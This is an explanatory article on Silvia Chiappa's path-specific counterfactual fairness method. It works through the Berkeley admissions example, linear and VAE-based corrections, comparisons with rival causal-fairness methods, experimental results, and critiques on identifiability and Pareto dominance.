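# Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness

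## What does path-specific counterfactual fairness require, and how does it differ from counterfactual fairness?

Path-specific counterfactual fairness (PSCF) defines a fair decision when a sensitive attribute affects the decision by several routes, some fair and some unfair. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, whose influence on a decision may be unfair. A decision about a person satisfies the definition if it would have stayed the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair routes only. Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam of the AI company DeepMind proposed the definition in a February 2018 preprint, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Chiappa published the conference paper under the same title at AAAI in 2019 as sole author, and thanked Gillam for his contribution.

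### The Berkeley admissions case

Chiappa's recurring example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Chiappa and Gillam use a dataset that records the sex, department choice and admission result of 4,526 applicants. They report that Berkeley admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) reports a narrower gap across all graduate applicants in the autumn of 1973, 44.3% against 34.6%. Yet each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and this alone lowered their overall rate. Textbooks use the case to teach Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within subgroups.

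A causal graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from causes to effects, makes the competing explanations explicit. Chiappa's graph for Berkeley has four variables: sex (A), qualifications (Q), department choice (D) and the admission decision (Y). The dataset does not record qualifications, but the argument depends on them. The arrows from A to D and from D to Y form a causal path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way. This path carries the influence of sex through department choice. A separate arrow from A directly to Y represents a college treating a man and a woman differently although they have the same qualifications and chose the same department. The last arrow runs from Q to Y.

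Chiappa considers the direct effect of gender on admission unfair, but says the effect through department choice is "not unfair as far as the college is concerned".

### Computing what would have happened

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others, but not how much. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, written as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents everything else about the individual that affects that variable.

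An invented college shows how this works. Qualifications are a score out of ten, and there are two departments, one ordinary and one competitive. The noise term for department choice sorts applicants into three types: 40% would choose the competitive department whatever their sex, 30% would choose it only if they were women, and 30% would never choose it. The college admits anyone who reaches the pass mark, and it asks one point more of women:

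| | Ordinary department | Competitive department |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for men | 5 | 7 |
| Pass mark for women | 6 | 8 |

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone assigned every applicant to a department, applicants' preferences would no longer matter, and any gap between men and women with equal scores would have to come from the direct arrow. Chiappa and Gillam reason the same way about the real data, where Berkeley's decisions no longer depend on sex once they set department by intervention.

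An intervention describes what happens to a population, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have happened to one individual, about whom something is already known, if some variable had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, work out counterfactuals using a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For example, the procedure can be used to work out whether a woman with a score of 6 who was rejected by the competitive department would have been admitted if she had been a man.

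1. **Abduction.** Infer her noise terms from what is known about her. Her application rules out the type who never choose the competitive department. Of the two types that remain, the chance is 4 in 7 that she would have applied there as a man too, and 3 in 7 that she would not.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for sex with the fixed value "male".
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream, keeping her noise terms. With probability 4/7 she still faces the competitive department, where the men's pass mark is 7, and fails. With probability 3/7 she is in the ordinary department, where it is 5, and gets in.

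Carrying over the noise terms makes this a comparison of the woman with herself, whereas an ordinary statistical comparison would compare her with a man who has a similar file. The drawback is that many different sets of equations fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable even if one can experiment on every variable.

### Counterfactual fairness

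Kusner and colleagues built their definition on this procedure. Write Ŷ for the decision that a program issues, X for the individual's other observed attributes and U for the noise terms. The program is counterfactually fair if, for every individual with attributes x and a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ that the sensitive attribute could take. In words: given all that is known about this person, each possible decision must be exactly as likely after the sensitive attribute changes, with all the consequences of the change, as it was before. The woman with a score of 6 had no chance of admission as a woman and a 3/7 chance as a man, so the invented college fails.

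Requiring equal admission rates when one intervenes on sex does not ensure that each applicant would get the same decision if their sex were different. Loftus and colleagues give an example in which half of all applicants would be admitted only as men and the other half only as women. The admission rate would be 50% whether every applicant's sex were set to male or to female, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision for that applicant.

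A variable is a descendant of A if one can reach it from A by following arrows. A program that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A does not change its inputs. Noise terms count as non-descendants, so a program may use estimates of them. It may also use a descendant of A if the influence of A cancels out overall, but this seldom happens by itself.

In a car insurance example, aggressive driving U causes accidents, Y = γU, and a preference for red cars. Car colour X also depends on race A, so X = αA + βU, but race does not affect accidents. An insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone therefore charges people for their race. A linear regression on both colour and race gives (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU, so the effect of race cancels out. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model can therefore create unfairness that including it would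 have removed.

This is a problem in the Berkeley case because department choice is a descendant of sex. If the invented college abolishes the extra point, the pass marks are 5 and 7 for everybody, and identical applications are treated identically. But the woman with a score of 6 still fails in the competitive department, and as a man she might have applied to the ordinary one and got in. Under counterfactual fairness, the college is therefore still unfair to her. To satisfy the sufficient condition, it would have to base its decisions on qualifications and on whatever part of an applicant's choice sex did not influence, while ignoring the department the applicant actually chose.

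### Effects along chosen paths

Exempting the path through department choice requires a way to change sex along some arrows but not others. Pearl (2013) provides one in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper originally from 2001. One of the paper's motivating examples is hiring discrimination, where a court wants to know whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of the other sex, with everything else the same. Pearl takes "everything else the same" to mean that the applicant's other attributes keep the values they had under the original sex. He credits the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with essentially the same criterion in 1992.

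In Chiappa's notation, Y_a(M_a′) is the outcome when the sensitive attribute is a along the direct arrow A → Y and a′ along the path A → M → Y, where M is a variable in between. One counterfactual sits inside another: first work out the value M would take under a′, then feed it into the equation for Y along with a. The value a′ is the baseline, the reference value against which one measures the effect; here it is "male". With angle brackets for averages over the population,

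direct effect = ⟨Y_a(M_a′)⟩ − ⟨Y_a′⟩

indirect effect = ⟨Y_a′(M_a)⟩ − ⟨Y_a′⟩

At the invented college before its reform, everyone who scores 7 would get in as a man, but only the 30% who would choose the ordinary department would get in as a woman. The total effect of being a woman is therefore a loss of 70 percentage points. The direct effect combines the women's pass marks with the departments these people would choose as men. Under that combination 60% get in, a loss of 40 points. The indirect effect combines the men's pass marks with the departments they would choose as women. Everyone still gets in, so the loss is zero. The remaining 30 points come from the two paths acting together, because at this score the extra point women need excludes people only in the competitive department, and being a woman makes choosing that department more likely. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect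 effects do add up to the total in linear models.

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of paths. Under Pearl's rule, the inputs to each variable's equation that arrive along a chosen arrow respond to the new value a, while all other inputs keep the values they would have had under the baseline. He describes this as switching off paths rather than holding variables fixed. A variable can lie on both a chosen path and an unchosen one, and holding it fixed would block both.

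### Chiappa's definition

The two formulas above average over a population, but Pearl also defines each kind of effect for a single individual. Chiappa uses the same switching to judge one person's decision: it is fair toward her if it coincides with the decision in a counterfactual world where her sensitive attribute differs along the unfair paths and nowhere else. For the Berkeley graph, with a for female, a′ for male and only the direct arrow unfair, this amounts to

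P(Ŷ_a′(D_a) = y | A = a, D = d, Q = q) = P(Ŷ_a(D_a) = y | A = a, D = d, Q = q)

Since the applicant is a woman, D_a is the department she chose. The test is to pretend that she is a man only at the moment of decision.

A woman with a score of 7 applies to the competitive department of the unreformed college and fails, because the women's pass mark is 8. If her sex is switched to male along A → Y, she faces a pass mark of 7 in the same department and gets in. Her rejection is therefore unfair, and Chiappa's method would replace it with the counterfactual decision. A woman with a score of 6 fails at either pass mark, so her rejection is fair under this definition, although it violates counterfactual fairness.

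If someone also labels the path through department choice unfair, D_a on the left-hand side becomes D_a′. Sex is then male along every path, and the condition becomes Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness. If nobody labels any path unfair, the two sides are identical and every decision satisfies the condition.

Kusner and colleagues had already seen the need for a path-specific definition, and their supplement discusses the Berkeley admissions case. They suggest that if sex affects admission only through department choice, one could say that sex is not a protected attribute in this setting. For the case where sex also affects admission directly, they define a "(path-dependent)" counterfactual fairness, which changes the protected attribute A but keeps every variable that is not on an unfair path at its observed value. Loftus and colleagues later wrote that path-specific effects were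 "only briefly mentioned" in that work, and offered a fuller version with nested counterfactuals.

The supplement's definition and Chiappa's agree on the Berkeley graph but differ on a graph that Chiappa uses to explain her method. In that graph, the sensitive attribute A affects a variable M unfairly, and it affects another variable L both through M and directly, along a fair arrow. Because L lies on an unfair path, the supplement's definition recomputes L with A changed throughout, which removes the fair influence along with the unfair one. Chiappa's nested expression, Y_a′(M_a′, L_a(M_a′)), keeps the individual's own value a on the fair arrow. The difference is easy to miss. In *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey co-written by Kusner and Silva, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) credit Chiappa with proposing path-specific counterfactual fairness, but the formula they print under that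 name matches the one in the 2017 supplement.

### Who labels the paths

The labels "fair" and "unfair" are moral judgements that the method takes as input and does not check. Kusner and colleagues defend labelling department choice "fair" by appeal to free will, arguing that applicants control the choice, whatever cultural conditions lie behind it. Loftus and colleagues call this "a judgement call", though one that many analysts would accept. They also quote Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who found no bias in the departments' decisions in the original study of the Berkeley data but still wrote that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

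In the 2018 preprint, Chiappa states without qualification that the effect through department choice is not unfair. The 2019 paper restricts this claim to the college's point of view. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) write that the path could count as fair if the question is the college's responsibility, but unfair if the question is society's responsibility and women avoid some departments because others discourage them. If the college were to lower admission rates in the departments that women prefer, the arrow from department to decision would itself be unfair. Choosing between such labels, they write, takes "careful ethical and sociological considerations" and may be impossible from a dataset alone. The rejection of the woman with a score of 6 is therefore fair if the path through department choice is fair and unfair if it is not, even though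 the data and equations are the same in both cases.

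## How does the method correct a decision?

The method corrects the inputs to the trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a person whose sensitive attribute differs from the baseline value, it computes what the variables on the unfair paths would have been under the baseline, and predicts the decision from those values. Chiappa first explains this with a linear model, where each step is simple arithmetic, and then replaces the linear equations with neural networks.

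### A linear model

The model has a sensitive attribute A, which is 0 for the baseline group and 1 for everyone else. A affects two variables, M and L, and an outcome Y. A further variable, C, affects M, L and Y but does not depend on A. In the census experiment later in the paper, A is sex, C is age and nationality, M is marital status, L is education and Y is income. The equations are

M = θ^m + θ^m_a A + θ^m_c C + ε_m

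L = θ^l + θ^l_a A + θ^l_c C + θ^l_m M + ε_l

Y = θ^y + θ^y_a A + θ^y_c C + θ^y_m M + θ^y_l L + ε_y

Each θ is a number learned from data. Its superscript is the variable on the left of the equation, and its subscript is the cause. The noise terms ε are independent of each other and have mean zero.

Chiappa treats the paths A → Y, A → M → Y and A → M → L → Y as unfair, and A → L → Y as fair. The arrow L → Y therefore carries both fair and unfair influence, so a method that ignored L would lose legitimate information.

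For a worked example, set C and all the intercepts to zero and choose some coefficients:

M = −2A + ε_m

L = A + 0.5M + ε_l

Y = −A + M + 2L + ε_y

For a person with A = 1, M = 3 and L = 4, the uncorrected prediction is −1 + 3 + 8 = 10. The correction has four steps.

1. Recover the noise terms. M is 3 although A lowered it by 2, so ε_m = 5. Of the 4 points in L, 1 comes from A and 1.5 from M, so ε_l = 1.5.
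2. Recompute M without the effect of A. This leaves the noise term, 5.
3. Recompute L from the corrected M, but keep A's own effect on L, which is fair: 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5.
4. Predict Y from the corrected values, without A's direct effect: 5 + 10 = 15.

The sentence that introduces the corrected equations in the paper mistakenly says to remove A's effects on M and L. The equations themselves keep the effect on L and remove the direct effect on Y, as the definition requires.

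In a linear model there is a shortcut. The path-specific effect (PSE) along the unfair paths is

PSE = θ^y_a + θ^m_a(θ^y_m + θ^y_l θ^l_m)

which here is −1 − 2(1 + 2 × 0.5) = −5. The 2018 preprint by Chiappa and Gillam presents the fair prediction as the ordinary prediction minus the PSE, and 10 − (−5) is again 15.

Counterfactual fairness would set A to 0 along every path, which gives M = 5, L = 4 and a prediction of 13. The difference of 2 is the fair effect through L. This effect works in this person's favour, and path-specific counterfactual fairness preserves it.

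Chiappa and Isaac need no noise terms for the Berkeley case, where only the direct arrow is unfair. The method has to recover them when an unfair path runs through another variable.

The subtraction shortcut fails outside linear models, because the same unfair treatment can affect different people by different amounts. At the invented college, the direct effect lowered the chance of admission for women with a score of 7 by an average of 40 percentage points. Adding 40 points back to each woman's chance would make no sense, because those who applied to the competitive department should have been admitted and those who applied to the ordinary one already were. Recomputing each woman's decision from her own noise terms gives the correct result for both groups.

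### Other methods on the same person

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) change the model instead of its inputs. Their method (FIO) looks for the parameters that make the observed data most likely while keeping the unfair PSE within a small range. The resulting model describes a "fair world" as close as possible to the real one. New applicants still come from the real world, and Nabi and Shpitser see no unique way to decide what M and L a given applicant would have had in the fair one, so they average over the possible values. Which variables they average over depends on the formula they use to estimate the PSE; with some formulas, they average over A too.

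Chiappa compares the two methods in an idealised case, where FIO's training sets A's effect on M and A's direct effect on Y to zero and gets every other coefficient right. In the example, the expected M is then 0 and the expected L is 1, so FIO predicts 2 for everyone with the same A and C, whatever their M and L. This prediction leaves out the 13 points that the person's noise terms contribute, 10 through ε_m and 3 through ε_l.

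Nabi and Shpitser accept this loss. They argue that ignoring some of what is known about a person is "unavoidable", because using information as effectively as possible is what produces discrimination. Chiappa replies that only part of the information is tainted. The recorded L of 4 includes −1 that came from A through M, so FIO cannot use L as it stands, even if training leaves the arrow from M to L unconstrained. Chiappa's correction removes the −1 and keeps the rest of L.

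That reply depends on an equation for how much of L is noise. FIO needs no such equation, and Loftus and colleagues describe the discarded information as one drawback of doing without it. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise explains that a model must represent the unobserved randomness explicitly to carry information about an individual into the counterfactual world. The choice between 15 and 2 therefore depends partly on how much one is willing to assume.

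In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) rewrite the regression for Y so that the unfair PSE is a single coefficient, which they can set to zero. They also train on past and new cases together, which avoids the averaging but requires retraining whenever a new applicant arrives. They apply this rewriting to Chiappa's linear model. If the other coefficients stay fixed, setting the PSE coefficient to zero gives the example person 15, the same as the correction. In a linear model, then, FIO's low prediction comes from the averaging, not the constraint. Nabi and colleagues add that their result requires no assumptions beyond the causal graph, whereas Chiappa's assumptions about latent variables are "often hard to verify in practice". But their constraint applies only to a population average, which does not guarantee fairness to each individual outside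 linear models.

Chiappa and Gillam also object that constraints distort the model of how the data arose. Nabi and Shpitser note that if only the direct effect is unfair and the model is linear, forcing that effect to zero is the same as dropping A from the regression for Y. The coefficients of variables that correlate with A then shift to compensate for its absence, as car colour stood in for race in the insurance example. Chiappa's method keeps A in the model during training and changes its value only when making a prediction.

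Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, constrain the predictor so that the influence of a proxy cancels out. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that A affects and that should not influence the prediction. In their linear example, a proxy P affects a feature X, with X = α_X A + βP + N_X, where N_X is noise, and the predictor is λ_P P + λ_X X. Setting P to a value p by intervention contributes (λ_P + λ_X β)p to the prediction, so choosing λ_P = −λ_X β removes P's influence and gives the predictor λ_X(X − βP).

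In the example, M is the proxy. Its coefficient in the equation for Y becomes −1, which cancels the M inside 2L, and the direct effect of A becomes zero. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. Chiappa objects that this discards everything in M, including the 5 points of noise unrelated to A. The objection is reasonable if the only problem is A's effect on M. However, Kilbertus and colleagues designed the constraint for variables that should have no influence at all, and the cancellation works as intended for those. They also leave λ_X free, so a refitted predictor would not give exactly 5.

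The table adds a second person, also with A = 1, whose noise terms are both zero.

| Method | M = 3, L = 4 | M = −2, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | −3 |
| Chiappa's correction | 15 | 2 |
| FIO, idealised | 2 | 2 |
| Constraint of Kilbertus and colleagues, other coefficients fixed | 5 | 2 |
| A set to 0 along all paths | 13 | 0 |

The three path-specific methods agree about this second, perfectly average person. They disagree only about how much of what makes someone unusual should count.

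Loftus and colleagues raise another objection, that subtracting the PSE from a prediction does not optimise anything, so it is unclear in what sense the result is the best fair prediction. They propose to extract latent variables from the observed variables that are known to be fair, and to train an unrestricted predictor on these. Where a variable lies on an unfair path, the predictor receives the values it would take under every possible value of A, with no indication of which one is real. For the example person, it would receive both M = 5 and M = 3. Someone with A = 0 and the same noise would have the same pair, so the predictor could not treat the two people differently because of M. Chiappa's correction always uses the baseline value, whereas this predictor learns from data how much weight to give each value. This method still needs structural equations to compute the alternative values.

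### When the equations are wrong

Suppose that in the fitted model, A lowers M by 2 for everyone, but it really lowers M by 4 for people with certain values of C. One of them has a true noise term of 5, so her recorded M is 1. The method adds back 2, estimates her noise as 3 and corrects her M to 3. Her corrected M should be 5, but the method treats the other two points of unfair effect as part of her individual characteristics.

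Chiappa demonstrates the problem on artificial data by adding a non-linear term in A and C to the equation for M. A linear model cannot represent this term, so it ends up in the estimates of ε_m, whose distribution then differs between the two groups. The correction relies on the noise being independent of A, but the estimated noise depends on A.

To fix this, she splits the noise into two parts, ε_m = H_m + η_m, and uses only H_m for the correction. Training must then push H_m to have the same distribution in both groups, because assuming in the model that H_m is independent of A is not enough. When Chiappa and Gillam fitted such a model to the artificial data without this added training step, H_m absorbed the non-linear term just as ε_m had.

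### PSCF-VAE

PSCF-VAE extends the procedure to non-linear models. It builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one neural network, the encoder, infers latent variables from data, and another, the decoder, produces data from latent variables. In PSCF-VAE, each variable that needs correcting has its own latent variable, H_m for M and H_l for L, which replaces the noise term. The decoder follows the causal graph. One network gives the distribution of M from A, C and H_m, another gives that of L from A, C, M and H_l, and a third gives that of Y from A, C, M and L. In Chiappa's experiments, each latent variable is a list of ten numbers with a Gaussian distribution.

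In the linear model, a person's data determine the noise exactly, but with neural networks they usually do not, and the exact distribution of H given the data is intractable to compute. The encoder approximates this distribution with a Gaussian whose mean and variance it computes from A, C, M and L. It does not use Y, which is not yet known for a new applicant.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. This is intractable as well, so a VAE maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. Write V for all the observed variables, V* for the same variables without Y, p for the decoder's model and q for the encoder's distribution. With angle brackets for averages over values of H drawn from the encoder,

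log p(V) ≥ ⟨log p(V, H)⟩ − ⟨log q(H | V*)⟩

The first term on the right is high when the encoder produces values of H that are plausible in themselves and let the decoder reproduce the person's data. The second term is higher when the encoder spreads probability over many values of H instead of concentrating it on one. To train both networks by gradient descent, the method computes each draw as H = μ + σE, where the encoder outputs μ and σ, and E is standard Gaussian noise.

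Nothing in this bound stops information about A from leaking into H when the model is wrong. Chiappa therefore subtracts a penalty from it, β times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. She takes the approach from *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), which used it because information about a sensitive variable can leak into the latent variables when that variable correlates with the label. For each latent variable,

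MMD = (average similarity within group a) + (average similarity within group a′) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

where a Gaussian function of the distance between two samples measures their similarity. If the two groups have the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero. The weight β sets how strongly training enforces this, and Chiappa writes that different values "might correspond to different levels of fairness". She also tried an adversarial approach, and reports that it gave similar results but was less stable.

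To make a prediction, the program draws 500 pairs of H_m and H_l from the encoder. For each pair, it generates M with A at the baseline, then L from this M with A at the person's real value, and then computes the expected Y with A at the baseline again. The fair prediction is the average of the 500 results. The steps are the same as in the linear example, but the program repeats them because the noise is uncertain. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) similarly recovers the noise and recomputes the data, using invertible neural networks called normalizing flows. These networks turn data into noise values and can be run in reverse to turn a chosen combination of noise values back into data.

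### Does the penalty belong there?

Kusner and colleagues had already rejected this sort of penalty in 2017, calling it "neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness" in their discussion of the Variational Fair Autoencoder. They argue that the inferred latent variables need no adjustment if a causal mechanism justifies the model.

Chiappa's penalty compares the latent variables of whole groups. In a correct model the groups' noise distributions match anyway, so the penalty should do little harm. Critics describe it as making the latent variables similar for people who have the same observed data but a different A. That would be a mistake, because in the linear example someone with M = 3 has a noise term of 5 if A = 1 but only 3 if A = 0. The critics' objection that the penalty is insufficient is harder to answer, because two groups can match overall while the estimates for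 individuals are wrong. For example, swapping the estimated noise of two women would leave the MMD unchanged.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) further objects that MMD penalties in causal VAEs also remove parts of the latent variables that correlate with A but are not caused by it. Under Chiappa's assumptions no such parts exist, since the noise is independent of A. But she introduced the penalty for cases where the assumed model is wrong, and in those cases it penalizes harmless correlations along with leaked unfairness.

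### One stage of training or two

FairLearning, Kusner and colleagues' algorithm for counterfactual fairness, also infers latent variables but uses them to train a separate predictor. It starts from a causal model already supplied or fitted. For each person in the training data, it samples the latent variables U given that person's attributes. It then trains a predictor of Y whose only inputs are these samples and the observed variables that A does not affect. For a new person, it averages the predictions over fresh samples of U.

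PSCF-VAE learns the encoder, the causal model and the predictor of Y together, by maximising one bound. Chiappa says that this "could be preferable" to two separate stages, but does not test it against FairLearning. There is also a case for separate stages, because FairLearning's predictor is never given A or anything that A affects. If the causal model is right, its inputs are therefore already fair, and training finds the best use of them. PSCF-VAE trains its predictor on uncorrected data and gives it corrected values only afterwards. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020), which reimplements the method for comparison, describes it as seeking fairness through "unfair predictive models". It therefore does not report the usual measures of unfair effect for PSCF, because they evaluate the trained model, while PSCF corrects the model's inputs.

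## How well does it work, and when can its corrections be trusted?

The published experiments measure how much the correction reduces accuracy, but not whether the corrected values match what would really have happened, because nobody can observe that for real people. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes. Those outcomes contain the unfair effects that the method removes, so even a perfect correction would disagree with some of them.

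### Three datasets

The first test appears only in the 2018 preprint. The real Berkeley decisions show no direct effect of sex, so Chiappa and Gillam altered the data to favour men over women. They trained on 3,500 applicants and tested on 1,026. A predictor that used both department and sex agreed with 71.6% of the altered decisions. One that used only the effect of department agreed with 67.9%, the score a fair predictor should aim for. The method reached 67.1%. Department choice needed no correction, but they passed it through a latent variable to see how much information this would lose, and agreement fell by less than one percentage point.

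This is the only experiment with a known target, but it is an easy case because only the direct path was unfair. The method therefore did not have to estimate what any other variable would have been.

The second dataset, UCI Adult, is harder. It comes from the US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chiappa trained on 32,561 people and tested on 16,281, treating the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status as unfair. Education, working class, occupation and hours worked could carry fair effects. The table gives test accuracy. In it, β is the weight of the penalty that makes the latent variables similar for women and men, and FIO is Nabi and Shpitser's constrained method.

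| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 82.7% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 0 | 81.2% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 5,000 | about 78% |
| PSCF-VAE, β = 10,000 | 73.4% |
| FIO, constraint too loose to matter | 73.8% |
| FIO, unfair effect almost removed | 73.4% |
| "Low income" for everybody | about 76% |

Neither version of the paper includes the last row. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicted this for everyone would be about 76% accurate. Chiappa's "fair accuracy" of 78% is only about two points better, whereas the uncorrected model is almost seven points better. The preprint compares its lowest score, 73.98%, to that of "a dummy classifier", but predicting $50,000 or less for everyone would score about two points higher.

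A successful correction can still score below 76%, because giving women the baseline value "male" along the unfair paths may raise their predicted incomes above the recorded ones, and each such change can count as an error. But some of the loss is unrelated to fairness. In the preprint, correcting only the women raised the lowest score from 73.98% to 76.44%. The men needed no correction, so their share of the loss came from passing their data through the latent variables.

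The comparison with FIO is also hard to interpret. FIO scored 73.8% even when its constraint was too loose to matter, so Chiappa attributes its low accuracy to averaging over marital status, education and work rather than to ensuring fairness. But averaging still leaves sex, age and nationality, and a well-fitted predictor with these inputs should do at least as well as a constant guess, which scores 76%. The shortfall suggests that FIO was also poorly fitted.

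The "fair accuracy" depends on a visual check. At β = 5,000, histograms of the latent variables look similar for women and men, but this does not guarantee that the individual estimates are right. Higher values of β also left the histograms with fewer peaks, which Chiappa interprets as lost information. She reports an unfair path-specific effect (PSE) of 3.64 for the unconstrained model, on a scale where 1 means no effect, but does not report the effect that remains with PSCF-VAE. Calculating it from the fitted model would be almost circular, because the correction is designed to remove the effect as that model defines it. A better test would use artificial data with known equations and compare each corrected value with the true counterfactual.

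The third dataset, German Credit, classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. Chiappa used 700 for training and 300 for testing, and treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through checking account, savings and housing as unfair. Accuracy was 76.0% without correction and at every value of β. The correction may have removed the unfair effect without reducing accuracy, or sex may have had so little unfair effect that there was hardly anything to correct. Chiappa reports neither the size of the effect nor the number of decisions that changed. With 300 test cases, sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points.

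### Unknown graphs and hidden causes

The method needs a causal graph, and Chiappa leaves relaxing this requirement to future work. Attempts to learn the graph from data or get it from a language model have had discouraging results so far. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, with paths such as sex → education → income. In the case study in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), no method, classical or based on a language model, reliably recovered the path on which the fairness conclusion depended. One step that made the graph more accurate overall also deleted an arrow from sex to brain volume that belonged to the true path.

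Even if the graph is correct, a hidden common cause can make a causal quantity unidentifiable, meaning that one cannot compute it from the available data and the stated assumptions. For example, if the unrecorded qualifications of the Berkeley applicants affect department choice as well as admission, the direct effect of sex is not identifiable. The preprint's appendix gives Shpitser's general rule, which groups together variables connected by hidden common causes. If the sensitive attribute reaches one member of a group along a path under study and the same or another member along a path not under study, the data cannot separate the two effects.

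*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if the Berkeley case has no such hidden cause, Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent criterion amounts to requiring that admission be independent of sex within each department.

Chiappa and Gillam suggested that latent-variable methods could learn the missing distributions by maximising the likelihood of the data. The 2019 paper omits this suggestion, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *PC-Fairness* why it fails. When a quantity is unidentifiable, two causal models can fit the data equally well but imply very different effects, so maximum likelihood gives no basis for choosing between them.

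Wu and colleagues calculate the range of possible effects instead. If every variable has finitely many values, each can respond to its causes in only finitely many ways. At the invented college, for example, an applicant might choose the competitive department always, never, only as a woman or only as a man. A causal model is then a set of probabilities for these responses. The observed data constrain the probabilities, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest effects the constraints allow.

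The bounds can be very wide. In a synthetic test with a hidden common cause, the true effect for one group was 0.15, and the bounds were −0.45 and 0.55. The bounds for the other three groups were just as far apart, and all four ranges included zero. Without hidden causes, the bounds on a population average were tight, at 0.177 and 0.184 around a true value of 0.179. But for people with one profile, the bounds on the total effect were 0.09 and 0.50, and the true value was 0.34. PSCF-VAE gives a single answer in such cases, and that answer depends partly on the form of its equations.

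On a simplified version of Adult, Wu and colleagues bounded the total effect of sex for eight groups, counting effects up to 0.1 as fair. Their bounds show unfairness in four groups and fairness in one, and leave three undecided. The approach still requires a known graph, and the number of response types grows exponentially with the number of causes. It only measures unfairness, and they leave building fair predictors to later work. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) continue this line of research.

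### Policies that nobody prefers

Suppose that the graph is right and every effect is identifiable. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that enforcing causal fairness still usually leads to policies that every stakeholder would want to replace. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as college admissions, with a limit on the share of applicants admitted. Each stakeholder assigns a value to admitting each applicant. For path-specific fairness, their first theorem makes four assumptions:

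1. Stakeholders agree on whether admitting a given applicant is better or worse than rejecting them, and they rank the applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
2. Applicants' values vary continuously, with no clusters at a single value. This must also hold jointly for the values applicants would have if their group were changed along the unfair paths.
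3. In every group, it is possible for some applicants to be worth admitting.
4. The policy has to be fair on average within each of finitely many categories of applicants, and it is possible for at least two of these categories to contain members of every group.

Then, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactual attributes, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is another policy within the admission limit that every stakeholder strictly prefers. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions exist but are negligible in the space of all distributions.

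Chiappa's definition conditions on everything recorded about a person. Continuous scores make the number of categories infinite, so the first theorem does not cover it. A second theorem covers conditioning on everything when there are finitely many applicant profiles and all of them occur. It assumes that a person in the other group could have had any profile found there that kept the features unaffected by the change of group. A fair policy must then give everyone with the same unaffected features the same chance.

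The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group has the maximum chance too. The same argument in reverse gives the same result for the first group. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulated college, where admissions decisions can use only race and test scores, the result is a lottery. Other policies would produce both more graduates and more diversity.

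This argument may not apply to Chiappa's method, for two reasons. First, as Nilforoshan and colleagues themselves note, if changing race shifts everyone's test score by the same constant, different pass marks for the two groups are fair and no lottery is necessary. Chiappa's linear model meets this condition because each person has exactly one counterfactual score. Second, the method corrects people only toward the baseline. It predicts how a woman would fare as a man but leaves decisions about men unchanged, so the argument cannot always be applied in both directions. However, this treats the two groups asymmetrically. When the counterfactuals are uncertain, a high-scoring woman receives an average over the men she might have been, which can be lower than the prediction for a high-scoring man.

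The theorems also assume that stakeholders care only about who is admitted. This excludes anyone who objects to unequal treatment in itself, whatever student body results.

### What it means to change someone's sex

All of these calculations treat sex or race as a variable that one can switch. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as well as Kasirzadeh and Smart, object to this on philosophical grounds. Nilforoshan and colleagues summarise the difficulty with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that one has to say what changing a person's race would involve before analysing race as a cause. The problem is worse if being a woman consists partly in how schools, employers and families treat a person, because there may then be no separate trait to change while everything else stays the same.

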